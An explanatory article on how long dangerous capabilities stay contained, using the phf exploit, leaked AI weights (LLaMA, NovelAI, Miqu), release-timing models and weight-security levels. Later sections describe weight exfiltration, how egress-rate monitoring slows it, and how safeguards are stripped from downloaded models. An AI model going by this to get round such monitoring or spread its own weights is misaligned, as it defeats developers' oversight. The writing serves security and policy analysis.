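# How long a dangerous capability can be contained before it spreads

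## What a containment window is

A containment window is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and the point where people outside the control of its holders can readily use it. A capability here is the practical ability to do a particular thing, such as swapping a face in a video. Dangerous capabilities usually start with very few people. A programmer finds a way into a common kind of server, or a company trains an AI model that can write attack code, and for a while hardly anyone else can do the same. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to other users.

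A web server flaw from the mid-1990s shows a containment window from start to end. Two common server packages shipped with phf, a small program that let visitors look up names and telephone numbers. A visitor who put a line break in a query could make the server run any command. Jennifer Myers found the flaw and posted the details to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, on 5 February 1996. In June a script appeared that automated the attack, and in August break-ins rose sharply. The containment window was the period of about four months when the attack was public but people with little skill had no tool for it. The dates come from *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), which draws on the incident records of the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that collects reports of computer break-ins.

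### Terms from software, AI and biology

In software, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it. Once they know about it, they can write a correction, called a patch, which users then have to install. The patch gap is the time between the patch's publication and its installation. For phf, advisories explaining the fix came out within weeks of Myers's post, but break-ins through the flaw continued until November 1998.

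An AI model is, for practical purposes, its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them, while developers of closed models keep the weights and offer access only through a service, where they can watch for misuse and cut customers off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall weights after release, and that users can remove a model's safeguards much more easily when they hold the weights. A hosting site may delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it somewhere else.

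Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The worry here is work that could make a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) spread more easily or do more harm.

### Five dates

In software, biology and AI alike, five dates keep coming up. The phf case supplies four of them.

| Date | What happens | In the phf case |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Someone shows that the thing works | By 5 February 1996 |
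| Publication or leak | The method or the file leaves its holders' hands | 5 February 1996 |
| First independent reproduction | A second group gets the same result without a copy of the original | None known; after Myers's post nobody needed to |
| Packaging | Someone turns the technique into a tool for people without the skill | June 1996 |
| Common harmful use | Harm stops being a rarity | August 1996 |

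The order in the table is not strict. A second group may reproduce a result before the first group has published anything. The security writer Bruce Schneier made this point about software flaws in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2000). Several people can find the same flaw at different times, which makes it hard to say who knows what. He gives this as one reason why the period before an announcement may carry enormous risk or none.

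The first demonstration may also happen in secret. In *Why It's Important to Publish the NSA Programs*, Schneier (2013) wrote of the US National Security Agency's hacking methods that "today's NSA secret techniques are tomorrow's PhD theses" and, a day later, the tools of criminals. This is an aphorism, not an estimate of how long each step takes. If outsiders don't know when the first demonstration took place and count from the first public one, they will underestimate the window. Arbaugh and colleagues had this problem with a flaw in BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses. CERT announced the flaw in April 1998, but some people were rumoured to have known about it for months, and the researchers could neither confirm the rumour nor rule it out.

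How a capability is packaged deserves more attention than it usually gets. The phf attack was easy even without a script, since an attacker only had to type a web address of the right form, yet most of the reported break-ins came after the script appeared. The script could only fetch the server's password file, and most reported incidents involved just that, although an attacker who understood the flaw could have taken over the machine. This suggests that most of the intruders ran the script without understanding the flaw.

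Arbaugh and colleagues found the same pattern in the other two cases they examined, and concluded that automation, more than disclosure, sets off widespread intrusion. But they picked the three flaws with the most recorded incidents, so their sample could not include a flaw that somebody scripted but hardly anyone then used. A script also can't be written until someone has disclosed the flaw, at least to the person who writes it, and they accept that disclosure may still drive intrusion indirectly. The three cases do show that publication alone can leave a capability with fairly few users for weeks or months.

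### Which pair of dates

The length of the phf window depends on which events mark its start and end. There was no recorded gap between demonstration and publication. Packaging came four months after publication, and common harmful use came six months after publication. The window was 33 months if measured to the last victim. All of these figures are correct, so people who quote different ones may still agree on the facts.

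The choice of starting point can matter even more when events move fast. In July 1998 the University of Washington announced a fix for its widely used mail server software without explaining what was wrong. Six days later an anonymous poster published the details together with a working attack script. Outsiders needed six days if we count from the announcement of the fix, but no time if we count from the publication of the details.

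By default, therefore, "containment window" means the time from first demonstration to ready use by outsiders, unless another pair of dates is given. Ready use most often begins with packaging, but it can begin earlier, on the day of publication or leak, if what gets out already works for whoever picks it up. Deciding when an attack is "ready" takes some judgement. In the case of phf, the intrusion record shows that few people used the attack for months after Myers described it, which suggests that the window was longer than zero, although one could argue that the attack was ready that day because it needed only a web address.

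*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of when to release AI models, treats the delay as over when a given actor can first use an adequate substitute for a specified capability. Each group of users therefore has its own window. An intelligence service that can steal a file or repeat the research may gain the capability long before an ordinary criminal does. Each capability also has its own window, even when one product offers several. An AI model that anyone can download might replace a restricted one for finding software flaws but still fall short of it at breaking into a network unaided, so the window would have closed only for the first capability. By default, "outsiders" means people without special resources or the original skill. The length of the window may be quite different for a state or a rival laboratory.

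Several similar terms are easy to confuse with "containment window". Schneier's "window of exposure" lasts from the creation of a software flaw until users have installed the patch. Everybody wants that window to be short, whereas defenders want a containment window to be long. *The Closing Window* (2026) is about the period in which governments could still restrain AI development as a whole. The closest term is "adaptation buffer", which the AI policy researcher Helen Toner coined in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the gap between the most advanced AI models and those that anyone can get. It is the same kind of gap as a containment window, seen as time to build defences.

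### Four things that can spread

A person usually needs several things to use a capability, such as an idea, a finished file, a skill and a material, and these spread at very different speeds.

Ideas are the hardest to contain. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous, from data hazards, where the danger lies in specific data, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea to work out the rest. Sometimes, he adds, learning that something is possible is enough. In those cases, the demonstration that opens a containment window also reveals part of what the holders want to contain.

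A file can hold anything people can put into words or symbols, such as a blueprint, a gene sequence, an exploit, or the weights of a model. Outsiders have none of it while its holders keep it locked up, but after one leak it spreads all at once, because copies cost almost nothing to make.

Skill moves with the people who have it and takes practice to acquire, because part of it is tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not fully pass on. But a skill barrier can also disappear. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) recounts that the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Today laboratories buy a machine, which is another example of packaging.

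Materials are the slowest to move and the easiest to watch, because someone has to make, ship and sell them. A scarce material also creates a chokepoint, where its supplier can refuse to sell. But the quantity a user needs may shrink. For AI the scarce material is computing power, and Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance, so this barrier can drop without anyone leaking anything. One estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at 4.6 million dollars or more. Two years later a company offered to match it for a tenth of that.

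The atomic bomb is an example of all four. After 1945 everyone had the idea, because everyone knew such a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union also had the file, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed it documents on the American design. It still needed four years, slightly longer than the original American project, to build a nuclear industry and relearn what the Americans had learned by doing. If the news reports that Dennis relies on are right, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. The file and material together appear to have saved Pakistan very little time, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb.

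The length of a window therefore depends on which ingredient is missing. On any one route to a capability, a user has to wait for the ingredient that takes longest to get. But there are usually several routes, such as theft, a leak, independent research or a rival's release, and the window closes as soon as one of them succeeds. An attack on phf required a short piece of text and a computer with an internet connection, and its window lasted months. The window for a nuclear bomb was longer because building one required an industry.

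### Containing and adapting

Containing a capability means limiting who has it, while adapting to it means limiting the harm it does once people have it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places both on a single chain of events: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm results, and wider damage follows. Measures that act on the first two steps change the capability or its availability. Adaptation leaves both unchanged and acts on one of the last three steps, by making dangerous use harder or costlier, stopping it from succeeding, or repairing the damage.

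Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one person in order to get into an employer's files. If an AI model writes such messages well, its developer can contain the capability by restricting who may use the model. A targeted company can't control that access, but it can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise the messages, and let very few of them open the sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such measures would hold up against AI.

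The boundary between containment and adaptation is not always sharp. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. If the capability is an AI model's ability to explain how to make a virus, screening is adaptation, because the explanation has already spread and screening reduces its effect. If the capability is the practical ability to make the virus, screening is containment at a chokepoint. Both descriptions are reasonable, which is another reason to specify the capability.

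How long a capability stays contained is also separate from how long defenders take to adapt, so a short window need not mean great harm. Attackers automated the BIND flaw in under two months, about half the time they took with phf. Yet break-ins through BIND lasted about six months, compared with more than two years for phf. Arbaugh and colleagues attribute this difference to faster patching by the administrators of BIND servers, which were part of the internet's basic infrastructure.

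## How the length of a window is measured and modelled

A containment window closes as soon as one route to spread succeeds, so estimating its length means modelling how soon each route might succeed. A task force of the US Defense Science Board (1970), which reviewed military secrecy for the Pentagon, listed independent discovery and clandestine disclosure among the ways secrets get out. *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on US government secrecy, adds accidental disclosure and the government's own decision to publish. An AI model can also spread when somebody sells access to it.

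### Adding up the routes

The simplest model gives each route a constant rate. A rate of 0.5 a year means that the chance of success on any given day is about 0.5/365, however long the wait has already lasted. The average wait is then one divided by the rate, or two years. The chance that a route with rate a has not yet succeeded at time t is e^(−at). If there are three routes and they are independent, the chance that none has succeeded is the product of three such terms:

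e^(−at) × e^(−bt) × e^(−ct) = e^(−(a+b+c)t)

If the routes by which a capability can spread are independent and each has a constant rate, their rates add. Suppose theft has a rate of 0.2 a year, independent reproduction 0.5 and a rival's release 0.3. Alone, theft would take five years on average, reproduction two years, and a rival's release three years and four months. Their combined rate is 1.0 a year, so the average window is one year. Perfect security against theft would lengthen it to only 15 months.

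The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year when the information is vital. The two figures are consistent if secrets leak at a constant rate. An average of five years means a rate of 0.2 a year, which gives an 18% chance that the secret is out within one year.

Better data come from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaws behind them became public. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5. A constant rate of discovery with the same average would put these points at 2.0 and 9.6 years, so it is a tolerable approximation but misses some of the early discoveries. No feature stood out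 as a predictor of a long or short life, though the number of exploits that had died may have been too small to reveal one.

The assumption that routes are independent is harder to defend. *On competing risk and degradation processes*, a paper on the statistics of failure, shows that the rates of different risks can't simply be added when the risks depend on each other. Routes to a dangerous capability probably do, since a public demonstration can prompt both thieves and researchers to pursue it at once. Suppose two routes each have a rate of 0.5 a year. The average window is one year if they are independent, but two years if they always succeed at the same moment. Adding the rates therefore underestimates the window when routes tend to open together.

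We can't learn from past cases how strong this dependence is. Once a file has leaked, nobody finds out how long an independent group would have needed without it. *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* (2026) restates the general result that analysts can't determine the separate waiting times from data of this kind unless they assume something about how those times depend on each other.

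The holders' own decisions change the rates too. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the probability that a leak reaches an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know the secret. When the leak is an overheard conversation between insiders, the probability seems to rise with the square of that number. A developer that shares a capability with more defenders may therefore speed up both defensive work and the capability's spread to adversaries.

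### Commey's model of who gets there first

Commey gives each group of users a single rate at which it finds an adequate substitute for a restricted AI model, by any route. The rate is s for sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service, and d for ordinary defenders. Open release would give both groups the capability at once, so Commey compares what each group loses under restriction.

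Access this year counts for more than access in ten years, so Commey discounts the future at a rate r. The chance that a group with rate x has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−xt). Weighting this by e^(−rt) and adding it up over all future time gives 1/r − 1/(x+r). Immediate release would have given 1/r. Under restriction the group therefore keeps this fraction of the access that release would have given it:

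x/(x + r)

The fraction rises with x at any discount rate, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when s is greater than d. With Commey's illustrative values (s = 0.95, d = 0.70 and r = 0.35 a year), adversaries keep 73% and defenders 67%.

A companion result for a fixed date t is that immediate release adds q × e^(−xt) to a group's expected capability, where q is the model's usefulness to that group. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the slower group gains more. This can also count against release when the adversary is the slower group. With s = 0.2 and d = 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary's expected capability after one year as to the defender's, because the defender would probably have found a substitute anyway. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, the adversary can gain more from release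 even when it is the faster group.

None of this settles whether to release. Commey scores each policy by its steady benefits, minus the continuing harm, minus a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse. Harm rises with the adversary's access and with misuse by opportunists, who would not have found a substitute themselves, and it falls with the defenders' access. In the simple, linear version of the model, broad release overtakes controlled access once s passes a threshold:

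s* = r × θ/(1 − θ)

Here θ is how much worse release is than control when the adversary has no other route, as a fraction of the most harm that the adversary's access could do. If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.53 a year, which corresponds to an average of 1.9 years for the adversary to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the adversary would have to find one in under nine months on average for release to be better. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe, there is no threshold and control is better however quickly the adversary finds a substitute.

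The threshold falls as defenders get better at building on each other's work, provided that (1 − f) × n is greater than d/(d + r) × k. Here n is the share of defenders that open release reaches, k is the share that controlled access reaches, and f is the friction that safeguards cause. With the illustrative values, the two sides are 0.87 and 0.12, so the condition holds easily. Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worthwhile if the casual misuse they deter and any irreversible loss they avoid together outweigh that friction and any benefits they lose. If a state adversary already has a substitute, restriction no longer delays it. Release is then better when the yearly gain in defence and other benefits, minus the added misuse, exceeds r times the one-time loss.

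Commey also ran a fuller version, in which each further step in the adversary's lead does more damage than the last. With the illustrative values, the best policy was to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then release it with safeguards. But that period is close to the two-year maximum Commey set, and immediate release with safeguards scored almost as well. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, release with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, a defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs and are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey widened the ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them.

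The main weakness is that nobody has measured s or d. Commey admits this and treats every input as illustrative. The model also excludes shocks that hit all actors together, competition for scarce resources, and learning between actors, and it treats a substitute as either adequate or not. It does show that if one knew the two rates, one would know whom restriction delays more. Much of the policy dispute depends on whether real adversaries are faster than real defenders, which is an empirical question.

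### The chance that defenders are ready in time

Suppose that a developer gives selected defenders a model now and plans to release it to everyone after a time w. The head start helps only if the defenders deploy protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the planned release. Let m be the rate at which they deploy. The chance that they do so in a short interval dt around time t is m × e^(−mt) × dt, and the chance that the adversary is still empty-handed at that moment is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to w gives:

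P = ∫₀ʷ m e^(−mt) e^(−st) dt = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)w))

This matches Commey's Proposition 5, which uses μ for m, λ_S for s and τ for w. The fraction m/(m+s) is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no deadline. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

Take m = 2 a year, so that deployment takes six months on average, s = 0.95 a year, and w = 0.4 years, or a little under five months. Then m/(m+s) is 0.678, the bracket is 0.693, and P is about 47%. The adversary gets there first in 22% of cases, and in the remaining 31% neither side has finished when the release comes. Changing one number at a time gives:

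| Input | Halved | As in the example | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment rate, m = 2 | 28% | 47% | 70% |
| Adversary's rate, s = 0.95 | 51% | 47% | 41% |
| Planned head start, w = 0.4 years | 30% | 47% | 61% |

The adversary's speed, s, matters little when the head start is only five months. Even if the adversary could never find a substitute, the defenders would be ready in only 55% of cases, because their work takes six months on average. The adversary's speed matters more as the head start grows. With no deadline, halving s would raise the chance that the defenders are ready first from 68% to 81%, as would doubling the defenders' speed, m. Commey gives a case where the adversary's speed is decisive. If m is 0.5, s is 4 and the head start is a year, the chance is 11%, and no extension could raise it above one in nine.

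The formula probably overstates the defenders' chances when the head start is short. It assumes a constant rate, which allows for deployment on the first day, whereas real protection takes several steps. Suppose defenders first build a fix and then get it installed, and each step takes three months on average. The average total is still six months, but the chance of being ready in time drops from 47% to 38%.

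The estimate of m also depends on what counts as deployment. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, a programme in which the AI company Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk could observe when software companies fixed their flaws but not whether or when users installed the fixes. A rate based on the companies' fixes alone would overestimate m.

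Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model these steps one by one as a game. In each round, a defender tries to detect a flaw, build a patch, test it or ship it, after which users install it gradually. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it is out. The developer moves first, choosing when each side gets the new model. They find that the defender's advantage depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities. Giving both sides the same model at once can leave the defender worse off, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. Giving defenders early access worked best across the range of inputs they tried, though those inputs came from a panel of language models standing in for human experts.

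Their support for early access depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker stays a generation behind during the head start, which sets s to zero in the formula above. Commey allows the attacker to find a substitute during that time, and shows that if the head start is the only benefit of waiting and waiting has a downside, the best head start shrinks towards zero as s grows. The two models therefore differ mainly in how fast attackers catch up.

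### What distorts historical estimates

Past windows are the obvious place to look for a value of s, but the record of them is skewed in several ways.

A secret starting date can hide a window. Public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, became public in a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. But James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had proposed the idea as early as 1970, according to the NSA. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* credits Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks with a workable method in 1973. GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997. Before then, a historian would have recorded no window, although it had lasted three years from Cocks's method or six from Ellis's idea.

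The same thing happens on a smaller scale with AI models. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results showing a second developer's model at a similar level on expert hacking tasks. The gap is 23 days if measured from the announcement and 65 days if measured from the first internal use. Glasswing's partners had also been using the model for several weeks before the launch, and their disclosures of flaws nearly doubled in March, so Mosk took February as his baseline.

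A window looks longer than it was when its end is kept secret. RAND's researchers could see when a flaw became public, but not when a rival intelligence service found it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry most about this kind of rediscovery. If such rediscovery is common, the true windows against a state adversary were shorter than 6.9 years.

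Leaving out cases that are still running makes the estimated window too short. More than half the flaws in RAND's collection were still publicly unknown when the data ended in March 2016. Suppose that, of ten secrets, four got out after one year each and six are still safe after five years. The average for the four that got out is one year. But all ten together have lasted 34 years with four failures, so if the failure rate is constant, the average window is about eight and a half years.

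The measured rate also depends on the counting period. RAND found that outsiders had discovered a median of 0.87% of a stockpile within 90 days and 5.76% within a year, and 40% over the full 14 years. If the rate of 5.76% a year had held for all 14 years, the total would have been about 56%. An average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13% a year. A rate taken from one of these measures may therefore be off by a factor of two or more if it is used in place of another.

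Failures to keep a secret are also easier to remember than successes. The Defense Science Board claimed that nobody had ever managed to keep a truly important discovery secret, and gave the feasibility of the atomic bomb as an example. But the board was unlikely to know of a discovery that another country had successfully kept secret. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, thought the claim contradicted the facts, and cited a method of detecting submarines that had stayed secret through years of work. Thousands of less famous inventions were also under secrecy orders, and the number of orders rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, according to U.S. Congress figures. An order in force does not prove that nobody else had the same idea, but a list of famous leaks leaves out nearly all of these inventions, so estimates of s from such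 a list will be too high.

How much such an error matters depends on the question. Suppose the adversary actually needs two years on average instead of about 13 months, so that s is 0.5 instead of 0.95. In the worked example, the chance that defenders are ready in time rises only from 47% to 51%. But the answer to Commey's question changes. Because 0.5 is below the defenders' illustrative rate of 0.70, restriction now delays the adversary more than the defenders.

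Partial substitutes make the window's end date less clear, and they can move it earlier or later. Mosk reports scores on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop working exploits. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21.4. If a score of 20 is enough for some attacker's purpose, the window had closed by 16 June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If the attacker needs a score of 50, neither rival model had closed it.

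The choice of test matters as much as the choice of threshold. On the UK institute's expert tasks, the second developer's model scored 71.4% against 68.6% for Mythos, so by this test it would be a full substitute. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) adds that the software around a model, which breaks up the work and runs the tools, can contribute a large part of the result. An outsider with a weaker model but better software may therefore have an adequate substitute earlier than a comparison of the models alone would suggest.

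## Leaked model weights

Leaked model weights give outsiders a trained model without the data, specialists and great deal of computing power they would need to train their own. Meta took about three weeks on 2,048 specialised processors to train the largest version of LLaMA, a language model it announced in February 2023. The files for all four versions came to about 235 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in a little over five hours.

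LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on, so there is no central copy the owner can have deleted. The developer also loses control over how the model behaves. If users find a way round a safeguard in an online service, the developer can fix it for everyone at once, but it can't fix copies on other people's computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also widely distribute a version without safeguards.

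### LLaMA, from February to July 2023

When Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, only researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for a copy, and they had to agree not to use it commercially. The versions ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

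On 3 March, seven days after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Futurism's *Loose Lips* concluded that the leaker was most likely someone with approved access. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that by the next day a user had the smallest version running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, less than the 24 gigabytes on the best gaming cards of the time.

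Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models, and Meta responded with takedown requests. The requests could remove the most visible copies but not the torrent. Meta's licence had more effect on people who wanted to stay within the law. The academic team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to supply the original weights themselves.

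A week later, on 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a laptop. It used quantisation, which saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At the original 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter version needs 14 gigabytes and the 65-billion-parameter version needs 130 gigabytes. At 4 bits, they need 3.5 and 32.5 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Within days, somebody ran the smallest version on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, although it took about ten seconds to produce each fragment of a word.

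LLaMA was still awkward to use because Meta had trained it to continue text rather than follow instructions. Researchers at Stanford University largely solved this on 13 March with Alpaca. They paid less than 500 dollars for 52,000 sample instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, then less than 100 dollars to fine-tune (further train) the smallest LLaMA on them. In their own small blind comparison, Alpaca's answers did about as well as the OpenAI model's. The team soon took its public demonstration offline, citing the cost and weak content filters, but it had already published the data and training code. Another programmer repeated the fine-tuning on a single gaming card within hours. Vicuna, which cost about 300 dollars to train, followed on 30 March.

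On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download and use commercially. If Meta would have done so without the leak, the leak gave the public a Meta language model 137 days early. But outside programmers had just shown how much they could do with the leaked model in a month, which may have made an open release more attractive to Meta.

An enthusiast with an expensive graphics card could run Meta's model about a week after Meta announced it, and someone with a good laptop could run it after two weeks. Containment lasted much longer if it is measured from May 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3, because nearly three years passed before people could produce text of that quality on their own machines. The leak ended this longer period too, but most of it had passed before Meta had a model to leak.

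When news broke that Meta's language model had leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", as The Verge reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Nobody appears to have traced a particular fraud or attack to the leaked copy, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, since a phishing message doesn't show which model wrote it. Criminals also had other models to use. WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker marketed to them in mid-2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, which its developers had released openly two years earlier.

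### NovelAI and Miqu

A closed model had leaked five months before LLaMA did. NovelAI, a subscription service owned by the US company Anlatan, launched an image generator specialising in anime on 3 October 2022. Within days, intruders broke into the company's systems, and a torrent with its model files and source code began to circulate.

The leak let people generate NovelAI-style images on their own computers, without a subscription or a company monitoring them. They could also modify the model or merge it with others. Image generation itself was not new, because NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from August 2022.

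Anlatan spent months trying to get copies of its leaked model taken down. In one takedown notice, preserved in a mirror of GitHub's archive, it complained that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code for the second time. On Hugging Face, someone posted a complaint about the leaked files that Anlatan had apparently sent to Google on 12 November 2022. The post appeared in a discussion thread for Anything V3.0, a popular model that many users believed was derived from NovelAI's, and another user dismissed it as spam.

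The clearest victim was Anlatan. Offenders used image generators of this period to make sexual images of real people, including children. But Stable Diffusion was free and legal to download, so it would be difficult to show that any such image depended on the leak.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people began to suspect that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on 31 January in a post that VentureBeat quoted, and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The file was a quantised copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2 for its first customers. Mensch didn't demand its removal, but suggested on Hugging Face that the uploader "might consider attribution".

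He also mentioned that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise it. A watermark may help identify who leaked a file, and so deter others from leaking, but it does not help recover the file.

Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests by users, according to The Decoder, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Anyone whose computer had enough memory could now run something close to a commercial model in private. But people had been able to download Mixtral since December, and there seems to be no record of harm from Miqu.

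| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | October 2022 | 3 March 2023 | Late January 2024 |
| Likely source | Intruders | Someone with approved access | A customer's employee |
| Time since outsiders first had access | A few days | Seven days | Up to four months |
| Already free to download | Stable Diffusion | GPT-J and BLOOM, both weaker for their size | Mixtral |
| What the leak added | A particular drawing style | GPT-3's level on a home computer | A modest gain in quality |

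In all three cases, the leak gave people earlier access to something that was close to being available. This limits how much harm we can blame on the leaks. It also limits what the cases can teach us, because a leak would matter most if the model were far ahead of the open alternatives, and none of these models were.

### What still limited users

To use the leaked LLaMA file in March 2023, a person needed a suitable computer and some confidence with a command line, which most people lacked. The original model also answered questions poorly. Volunteers removed these barriers within weeks because they enjoyed the work.

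A third limit was that better models were easy to access. ChatGPT had been free to use since November 2022, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 to paying customers on 14 March 2023, eleven days after the leak. Someone who only wanted a persuasive email had little reason to use LLaMA. The leaked model mattered mainly to people who wanted privacy, freedom from a company's rules or the ability to modify it.

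Hardware would be a greater obstacle with a leading model today. Developers seldom publish the size of their closed models, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding them in memory would take thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes each, which almost nobody has at home. A criminal group could rent the processors, though the rental company might be able to stop the group, and a state could use its own. If such a model leaked, the capability would probably spread to well-funded groups at once and to hobbyists only after somebody had produced a smaller version.

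### How developers protect weights

The usual yardstick is the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. Each level describes the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them as follows.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
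|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of them |

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others: it requires only that one could plausibly claim such protection.

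Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outside teams to test the defences. The size of the file also slows theft. Sending out a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but about 93 days at one megabit a second. If a developer can hold unexplained outgoing traffic to a low rate, a thief has to remain undetected for months. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* applies this idea to a model's answers, which have to be sent out, to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

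For the highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government standards for classified work, which a start-up can't adopt quickly. These include standards for secure rooms and for equipment whose stray signals might reveal data.

Published estimates of the laboratories' security disagree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a policy proposal from July 2025, states that no company meets SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Security may have improved in between, or the two assessors may have judged the same defences differently. Neither estimate comes from a public audit. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate because the companies don't state their level. The speaker also said that some researchers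 still had weights on their laptops, but expected laboratories to confine them to data centres.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a set of internal security requirements meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once. The standard does not cover states that develop new techniques for a particular target. Anthropic expects to need a higher standard later.

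Weights are easier to guard than know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model are scattered across code, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A competitor may also get some of a model's ability without obtaining the weights, by training its own system on the model's answers, which is called distillation. US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

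### Thefts and breaches up to late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with the theft of NovelAI's weights, unless the finding covers only leading models. The finding also doesn't rule out undisclosed thefts, since a state that stole a leading model would have good reason to hide the theft and little reason to share the weights.

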